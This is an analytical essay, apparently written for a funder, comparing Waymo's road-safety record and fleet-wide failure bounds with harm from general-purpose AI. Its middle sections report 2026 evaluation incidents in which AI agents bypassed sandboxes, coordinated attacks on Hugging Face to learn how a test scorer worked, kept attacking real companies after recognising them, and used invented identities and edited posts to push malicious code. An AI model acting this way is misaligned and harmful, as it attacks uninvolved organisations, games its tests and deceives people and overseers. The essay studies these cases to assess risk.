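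Chance has a large effect on a number that small. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, if Waymo's cars were as deadly as human drivers, there would be a 5% chance of no deaths over that distance and a 20% chance of no more than one. If the cars were twice as deadly, there would be a 15% chance of three or fewer. One, two or three deaths would therefore be compatible with the cars being either safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison, and does not report deaths separately.

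It can also be unclear which deaths to attribute to the cars. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)). Dallas is not one of the cities in Waymo's comparison. If it were, Waymo would probably count his death, because it ignores fault. That one death would equal a third of the deaths human drivers would be expected to cause.

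*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. It uses the death rate from human driving at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

Their simplest case is a fleet that never kills anyone. Let *R* be the probability of driving one mile without a death. The probability of driving *n* such miles in a row is *Rⁿ*. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, *n* has to be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

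*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(*R*), where *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109

The required distance is 275 million miles if nobody dies, but a single death would raise it to well over 400 million. In June 2026, Waymo was about 4 million miles short of the lower figure, which is around a week's driving, since by its own account it was covering over 4 million miles a week.

Measuring a death rate is harder than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would require data on (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. A fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before causing that many.

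They also considered a fleet that really is 20% safer than human drivers and asked how far it must drive to prove it. They wanted 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test would detect the improvement. Writing *h* for the human death rate per mile and *a* for the driverless rate, the formula is:

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *a*))²

This comes to 11.3 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 518 years to cover that distance, and Waymo would take about 54 years at 4 million miles a week. A larger improvement could be detected sooner. If driverless cars had half the death rate of human drivers, an exact Poisson calculation gives about 1.8 billion miles, or about seven more years at Waymo's pace.

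Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish a car's safety before release by test driving alone, and will also need methods such as simulation. Waiting for more test miles would lead to avoidable deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results are encouraging, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

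### What the cars have in common

The harm one car can do is limited, but that limit doesn't protect people if many cars fail together. The most obvious thing the cars share is software. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove into the water. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and regulators estimated that 100% of them had the defect (Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026)). A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. For Waymo, the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars can often stay in service.

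The cars share maps as well. On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions and sent the interim update to every affected car. This is an advantage over ordinary cars, which owners have to take to a garage, but the same process can also send a mistake to thousands of cars in a day. The update did not end the problem, and Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May when its cars were still entering flooded streets.

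When a driverless car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to remote assistance staff in an office. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a question about whether the bus had active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", as Land Line reported, and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. That wrong answer affected one car, but many more could be affected if the office lost its connection or received too many requests at once.

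A hostile takeover would be worse than any of these faults. Collision avoidance usually stays on in a faulty car, but an attacker who could send commands to a fleet might turn it off. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes from cyberattacks as a possible new danger of driverless cars but do not estimate the risk. None of the Waymo recalls and investigations described here involved an attacker, so they provide almost no evidence about how likely a takeover is.

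### The shared failures so far

In December 2025, the power failed across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock (IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026)). This was a common cause failure, in which one event, the power cut, made many cars fail at once. Stopping is often the safest choice for a single car that can't handle a situation, but when many cars stop across a city during an emergency, they can block the streets that ambulances and fire engines need.

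By then, Waymo was already dealing with a failure involving school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. The software could therefore treat a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as being in the way, and make it drive on. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes this explanation from the recall documents, which trace the fault to software releases from 20 August 2025 onwards. The rule about priority vehicles is sensible in most traffic, and testers could easily have missed how it would work beside a school bus.

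Austin's school district documented 19 violations in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, including one in which a student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools knew of six. NHTSA thought there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week (NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025)). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people had worked throughout.

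Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the cars were now "better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). But Waymo received another citation in Austin on 1 December. The district had asked the company to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and Waymo refused (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)).

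In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and most of the violations that prompted it happened after the update (Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements could be true, since later updates may have succeeded where the November one failed. The causes may also differ, because in the January case the car stopped correctly and a person gave it the wrong answer. Investigators found that six vehicles in all passed that bus, so other drivers were breaking the same law. Testing Peña's claim would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, which a count of citations does not show.

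The freeway failures lasted longer. Waymo began taking passengers on freeways in November 2025. The following April and May, its cars in Arizona and California drove past closed ramps and into construction zones. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, recalled that it sped up among the construction signs and that police chased it (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo paused its freeway service in May and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, after more than a dozen such incidents. It resumed the service in July and was expanding again by August (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026)).

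On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

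Waymo said that the incidents on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions and called them "largely isolated incidents". It continued to serve city streets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One is for driving in closed freeway lanes and has no permanent remedy yet. The other is for failing to obey officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop at a junction, but passing traffic hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle.

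AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-enthusiast site's account of the filings, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Eleven incidents in six weeks, all after an earlier recall for a similar fault, do not look isolated. The three cars on 9 November entered the same closure, most likely because they share a defect.

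NHTSA opened an investigation into the driverless Cybercab made by Tesla, Waymo's best-known competitor, one day after the car's launch in Austin (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). An earlier investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology followed 58 incident reports (BGR, *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*). These reports aren't enough to compare the two companies' crash rates. A shared fault could affect many more Teslas than Waymos, since Tesla has sold millions of cars to the public, but most of those have a driver who is supposed to be watching the road.

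### Why the injury figures barely change

Hardly any of these failures hurt anyone, so they add almost nothing to injury counts. Suppose there were 25 incursions into construction zones in 2026, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of seriously injuring a worker. The chance that nobody was seriously hurt would be 78%. If one worker had been, Waymo's total of serious crashes would have risen from about three to four, and its published rate would still have rounded to 0.01 per million miles. So the cars could have a serious defect on one kind of road while their overall record remained excellent.

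The figures do not include gridlock. If a patient dies because stationary robotaxis have blocked an ambulance, no police officer records a crash. Waymo does count crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but those crashes are only part of the harm.

California's regulator acted on the cars' behavior without waiting for injuries. Hoffmann and Frase would class that behavior as a harm issue. Acting this way seems reasonable when cars share a defect, because they will repeat the mistake wherever they meet the same conditions. But nobody publishes a human benchmark for entering closed lanes or passing school buses, so it is hard to say how much worse the cars were than human drivers.

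### How many people a fleet-wide fault could kill

The November recalls cover 4,488 cars, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. Assuming the fleet drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 15 to 20 mph, a rough estimate is that between 1,200 and 1,600 cars are moving at a typical moment. At a busy time, it might be half the fleet, or about 2,240.

The first case is an accidental defect that makes the cars 100 times as deadly as human drivers, or 110 deaths per 100 million miles. This is a severe assumption, since no known defect has come close to it. At that rate, the number of deaths depends on how long the defect lasts. The school-bus fault lasted 89 days, from the first affected release to the completed update, but few people noticed it at first because nobody was hurt. Waymo would notice much sooner if a defect were killing people.

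A takeover could do its damage in minutes. The table gives the death toll if an attacker controlled every moving car and one in four killed somebody. That proportion is a guess. Many cars would crash at low speed or hit something other than a person, while a few might hit a crowd and kill several people. The last row gives the toll if there were one death for every car in the fleet, which is more than an attacker could plausibly achieve.

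| Fault | Calculation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly defect, corrected after a week | 4 million miles × 110 per 100 million | About 4 |
| The same defect, corrected after 89 days | 51 million miles × 110 per 100 million | About 56 |
| Takeover at a busy time | 2,240 cars × ¼ | About 560 |
| One death for every car | 4,488 cars × 1 | About 4,500 |

Waymo's present fleet could therefore plausibly cause at most several dozen deaths through an accidental defect and several hundred through an attack. About 100 people already die on American roads each day, so the takeover would kill as many people as five to six days of ordinary traffic. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the takeover would be severe (level 4) and the 56 deaths would be substantial (level 3). One death for every car would reach the thousands that OpenAI's framework requires for severe harm.

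None of these figures shows how likely such a fault is, and there is no record from which to estimate the probability of a takeover. The car team could reasonably argue that preventing one deserves more attention than improving cameras, although that is not the project it has proposed.

The bound also grows with the fleet. Land Line reported that Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, plans to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. Under the assumptions used for the takeover, the bound for a fleet of that size would be 3,750 deaths, without allowing for a truck's greater weight and speed. For a million robotaxis all running the same software, it would be 125,000.

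Operators can reduce this exposure. If Waymo installed each update on 5% of its cars and waited a week before updating the rest, a deadly defect found in that week would cause about a twentieth of the deaths in the table's first row. Staggering updates would do little against an attacker who could send commands to every car directly. An emergency stop inside each car that no remote command could override would be better protection, but a false alarm might leave the whole fleet stationary in the road, as the cars were in San Francisco.

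## General-purpose systems, and narrow systems with catastrophic reach

Waymo's worst case could be estimated because a car can hurt only the people it can reach and Waymo knows how many cars it has. Nobody can do the same calculation for a general-purpose model, because its developer does not know everything that people use it for or connect it to. The worst case is therefore hard to put an upper limit on, though it is not necessarily large. But in 2026 general-purpose agents broke into the computers of several real organisations while their developers were testing them, so there is now detailed evidence about how such failures spread and what stops them.

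### How generality can widen harm

Many products can run on one model, which is the simplest way for a single fault to spread widely. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and withdrew it within days. Several hundred million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault could affect advice about money or health as easily as comments on a school essay. OpenAI could correct every copy at once, much as Waymo can, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't, because other people run their own copies.

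A general model's useful skills can also serve harmful ends. The ability to find weaknesses in a program helps both people who want to repair it and people who want to attack it, and safeguards often can't distinguish between them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use an open-weight model on its own machines instead.

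Harm can spread further when a model acts on its own. A chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person follows it, whereas an agent can send a message or change a file directly, including in places its user never had in mind. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a case from July in which Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page belonging to the Philadelphia police, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it. The task involved no hacking, and the model was not particularly powerful.

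Copies of an agent can also work together if they can exchange messages. They can divide up a job and share what they find, so a group may manage something that no single copy could. Testers who examine one copy at a time would not see this. Two driverless cars with the same defect, by contrast, will make the same mistake independently.

The last difference is that a general model has no operational design domain for its developer to test against, or to narrow when something goes wrong. A small change to the model's instructions or access may also change what it does.

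These mechanisms explain how harm could spread widely, but not how often it will. Some also apply to narrow systems, since thousands of firms may rely on one accounting program.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had to solve one task from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, alone and without internet access. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of what followed to a research model it never intended to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part.

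OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had bypassed their isolation and were using an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would produce information for the other agents. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-running one, would probably not have reached.

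The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents had already worked out the answers they needed, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

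Hugging Face had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, in a timeline that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes at length (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). METR's explanation is better supported, because its investigators could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack the company. The attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not run the kind of check they were trying to fool.

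Some agents recorded that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, then another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. If each had independently had a 1% chance of joining, about five would have done so. A developer who tests one agent in isolation and finds that it almost never attacks outsiders could therefore be badly wrong about how a group of agents would behave.

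In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to controlling parts of several clusters. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for many of the company's services. But the only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to the tests, according to the timeline Schneier quotes. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the machines the agents had entered and replace the stolen credentials.

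Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, and ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. Luck may have helped, because many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July for reasons METR could not establish.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack only on 20 July, a week after it had ended.

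METR's inquiry was independent but limited. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and to read more than a thousand very long transcripts they had to rely heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact the report, although METR states that no important redaction went undisclosed. The agreed scope also did not cover whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances, which is the most important question for rating severity.

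### The breaches that Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar failures in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found Claude models had broken into three real organisations in six of the runs. The models had been asked to break into fictional companies and told that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test environment.

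In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four, the model's reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the model continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5, a newer model, published a malicious software package in a public library used by programmers. The package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. The library's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour. An unreleased model broke into the third organisation after scanning about 9,000 possible targets, but it stopped by itself once it concluded that the target was real.

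The earliest breach happened in April, so up to three months passed before anyone knew. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. The failures were also rare, occurring in one run in about 23,500.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. It also notes that the newest model behaved best, though it is cautious about drawing conclusions from three cases. The false information explains much of the models' behaviour, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and the British government's tests make its explanation look incomplete.

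### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models before and after release. On 28 July its monitoring detected unusual data leaving one of its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff examined 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise involving seven models and found that agents in ten runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

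In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world. It stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

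AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from a sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task without going beyond its scope, but agents also misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

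Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included at least one such action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

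The 21% is far above the one in 23,500 that Anthropic found, although Mythos 5 appears in both sets of tests. Anthropic's total covers many models and exercises, and most of the exercises presumably gave the agents no reason to look for real targets. A general model's failure rate depends so heavily on the task, the instructions and the access that a funder has no single figure to compare with Waymo's crashes per million miles.

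In October, Anthropic published its own review of the British case. According to the Associated Press, the company found that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began". Telling the model that it was dealing with real developers did not reliably change its behavior, so a false belief that it was in a simulation cannot be the whole explanation, at least for that model. Anthropic said its newer models were less likely to take such destructive actions.

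### Observed harm and projected harm

Painter (2026), METR's president, argued in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do. The observed harm from these incidents is modest. None of the accounts reports a death or an injury. If each row in the database that Opus 4.7 reached identified one person, the breach would be at level 2 (minor) on the scale that Saeri and colleagues used. The Hugging Face intrusion may have reached level 3, which begins at $1 million. METR's share of the investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. None of the incidents comes near the $1 billion threshold in California's law.

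More incidents are likely to come to light. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That total is a poor guide to severity, because most of the incidents may be blocked attempts or trivial breaches of the rules.

General systems may also have done harm through ordinary conversation. Several families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. If they are right, this harm is more severe than that of all these break-ins.

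The main argument for treating the intrusions as serious is that agents with the same abilities could do far more damage with a different target or purpose. OpenAI made this argument when it called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further and suggested that it might be the last one we get.

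In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program and caused damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. NotPetya involved no AI, and the program that carried it was highly specialised. But the attack shows how far malicious code can spread once it is inside software that many firms install.

An agent might do harm on a comparable scale if it corrupted a popular package. Mythos 5's package ran on 15 systems in an hour because hardly anyone had a reason to install it. For a rough calculation, suppose a million systems install the popular package each day and the library again takes an hour to remove it. About 42,000 systems would run the malicious code. If cleaning up each one cost $24,000, the total would be about $1 billion, enough to count as catastrophic in California. The installation rate and the cost are invented, and the agents in the British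 tests failed at the most important step, getting malicious code accepted into software that people already trusted.

Harm could also come from the response to an incident. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible when it first disclosed the attack. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement five days later. Until then, a government inclined to suspect a foreign rival would have had no public evidence that it was wrong.

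### Narrow systems that could do great harm

If generality determined severity, the most dangerous systems would all be general. Several narrow ones are plainly more dangerous than most chatbots.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began trading with new software that it had installed on all but one of its servers. When the market opened, an obsolete program on the remaining server began sending out orders without keeping track of those it had already filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Staff later made the problem worse by removing the new software from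 the servers where it was working.

On the scale of Saeri and colleagues, Knight's loss is level 4 (severe), higher than any agent incident so far. The program did not learn from data, so some people would not call it AI. The case shows that a system with no general ability can do great damage if it acts quickly and has access to a lot of money. However, most of the loss fell on Knight and its shareholders, and new investors rescued the firm within a week.

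Military early-warning systems are even narrower, but the harm that could follow from an error is among the most severe possible. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the system registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. The error caused no observed harm but could have led to nuclear war, although Petrov's superiors might also have doubted the warning had he passed it on. The potential severity came from how the military might respond to the system's output, and an important safeguard was a person who had a few minutes to assess it.

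Biological design tools are narrow systems that scientists train on biological data to propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, argued in 2023 that language models could increase the number of people able to misuse biology, while design tools could increase the maximum harm a skilled group could do.

No publicly known attack has used such a tool, so all of this harm is projected. Turning a computer design into a weapon would also be hard, since someone would still have to make it and get it to work. One obstacle is that companies selling synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the screening software often missed toxins that AI tools had redesigned. The researchers did not make any of the toxins. They worked with the suppliers on an upgrade that caught most, but not all,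 of the designs they considered most likely to work.

The two kinds of system can also combine. If a general-purpose agent learns to operate a design tool, someone without specialist training may be able to do more with the tool. A funder who assessed the agent and the tool separately could underestimate the risk from both.

### Generality and severity as separate questions

Many uses of general-purpose models could do very little harm. A language model that only summarises the minutes of a gardening club can at worst produce a bad summary. The same model may also be connected to a bank's payment system, where a failure could do far more harm. The table therefore separates how general a system is from how much harm one failure could do in its present use.

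| | Low possible severity | High possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Domain-specific** | Chess computer; spam filter; film recommendations | Nuclear early warning; automated trading with large sums; biological design tools; a very large robotaxi fleet |
| **General-purpose** | Summaries of club minutes; recipe suggestions; a chatbot with no access to other systems | Agents with internet access and stolen or powerful credentials; one model used across hospitals, banks and ministries |

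All four boxes contain real systems, so generality by itself is a poor guide to severity. The high-severity systems all have access to something valuable or dangerous, combined with speed, large numbers or weak defences. This supports Williams and Yampolskiy's remark that current AI can do harm only through the power that people put directly in its control, but the Hugging Face intrusion is an exception. OpenAI's agents started with access to a package service and used it to gain control of Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had given them.

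Generality has more effect on how easily a system can move from the left column to the right. Somebody would have to rebuild a chess computer to make it dangerous, but an office worker could connect the model that summarises the club's minutes to an email account and a bank account in an afternoon, without telling the model's developer. A general system's severity rating can therefore go out of date faster than anyone can revise it.

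The boundary between the rows is also becoming less clear. In 2024, Waymo's researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Waymo has since said that it used Gemini to train the part of its robotaxis' driving model that interprets rare and complicated scenes. The robotaxis are still domain-specific, because Waymo builds and deploys them only for driving, but they may now share some of Gemini's weaknesses.

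The foundation should therefore give little weight to the term "general-purpose" in a proposal's title. The second team should say what the models it studies can affect, or could come to affect, and who would notice if they exceeded their intended limits. A proposal about trading software or design tools should answer the same questions.

### The normal-technology argument

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even the possible severity of harm from advanced AI depends mostly on people. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and are especially careful where mistakes could do serious harm. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that a company would not put an AI system in charge of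 anything important until the system had proved reliable in less important work, so dangerous faults should appear while they can do little harm.

They also extend their point about phishing, that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. DNA screening is another such defence, since it does not depend on controlling the tool that designed the sequence. Nobody can predict every danger, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

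Much of what happened in 2026 fits this account. A maintainer refused the malicious code, a software library removed the malicious package, and Hugging Face expelled several hundred agents with help from its own AI tools. Anthropic's models got in through basic weaknesses the organisations could have fixed, such as poor passwords. AISI itself recommends ordinary security measures as the most effective response.

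Other facts fit the argument badly. It depends on people deciding how much power a system gets, but OpenAI's agents took power that nobody had offered them. It also depends on people acting on early warnings, but OpenAI had warnings from late May onwards and kept testing, apparently because the staff who saw them and the leaders who could have acted did not have the same information. The defences were also patchy, since two of the organisations that Claude entered noticed nothing. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of its cases.

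Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, rejected the comparison with electricity in their 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They pointed out that people in careful professions such as medicine had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve. Slow official adoption gives little protection if individuals use the technology anyway. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, leaving society less time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

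The two sides later found that they disagreed less about current systems than about future ones. In a joint essay, they agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. So the dispute is largely about when those stronger systems will arrive, and experts differ widely on that. The normal-technology account explains fairly well why current systems have done limited harm, but it is much less reassuring about agents that improve faster than the defences around them.

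### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

All of this assumes that a catastrophe would be a sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh calls this kind of risk "decisive" and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and overwhelming, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic institutions, until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. She imagines manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and economic disruption making one another worse over several years.

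General-purpose systems seem well suited to causing harm of this kind because they operate in so many institutions at once, though narrow recommendation and surveillance systems could also contribute. The hypothesis is difficult to test. It has no threshold for how much damage is too much, and Kasirzadeh's example is a scenario rather than a forecast. Societies also repair themselves, so the harms may not accumulate in practice.

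Her distinction does expose a weakness in relying on society's defences, which is that they can wear out. Suppose the people who review code for public software projects catch 99 out of every 100 malicious submissions. If agents make 500 such submissions, about five will probably get through, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. If the extra work tires the reviewers so that they catch only 95 in 100, the number rises to about 25. Someone rating the submissions one at a time would record about 475 failed attacks and 25 small breaches, and might not notice that the reviewers were getting worse.

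## Comparing common, limited harm with rare, vast harm

An accidental defect in Waymo's present fleet might kill several dozen people, while nobody can set an upper limit on the harm from a general-purpose model. The foundation can't tell from this difference where $10 million would do more good. A vast harm may be so unlikely, or so hard to prevent, that a grant to prevent it would save fewer lives than a grant for better cameras.

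### Three numbers and a break-even point

For each proposal, the foundation needs the probability of the harm over a stated period, its severity, and the share of the risk that the work would remove. It can multiply the three to get the expected harm prevented, then divide that by the cost to compare the proposals' marginal value.

The figures in this example are invented. Programme A is certain to prevent 1,000 road deaths. Programme B costs the same and reduces the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. The reduction is 1% in relative terms, so a risk of 10% would fall to 9.9%.

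| Probability of the catastrophe without B | Deaths if it happens | Expected lives B saves | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million | 100 | A |
| 10% | 1 million | 1,000 | Tie |
| 1% | 8 billion | 800,000 | B |

Let *L* be the number of lives A saves, *p* the probability of the catastrophe, *S* the number of people it would kill, and *r* the share of the risk that B removes. B saves *prS* expected lives. The programmes tie when *prS* = *L*, so the break-even probability is:

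*p\** = *L* / (*rS*)

With a million lives at stake, the break-even probability is 1,000 / (0.01 × 1,000,000), or 10%. With eight billion at stake, it falls to one in 80,000. If B costs three times as much as A, it is three times as high. A funder who is more certain of *p* than of *r* can solve for *r* instead. If the million-death catastrophe has a 1% probability, B must remove 10% of the risk to match A.

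The example is too optimistic about both teams. Waymo counted only seven crashes that hurt a pedestrian in 271 million miles, so preventing even one death over that distance would be a good result for better detection in rain. If each $10 million grant to team B removed 1% of the remaining risk, a hundred grants would remove 63% of it for $1 billion, which seems too cheap. Suppose instead that the car project prevents one death and team B's project removes a thousandth of 1% of the risk. The break-even probability is then 1 / (0.00001 × 1,000,000), which is again 10%.

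### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The foundation can also compare whole problems before it looks at particular projects. A common test comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on choosing careers that do good. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, mostly written in 2017, divides the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

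- Scale: good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability: share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness: percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When someone multiplies the three, the middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

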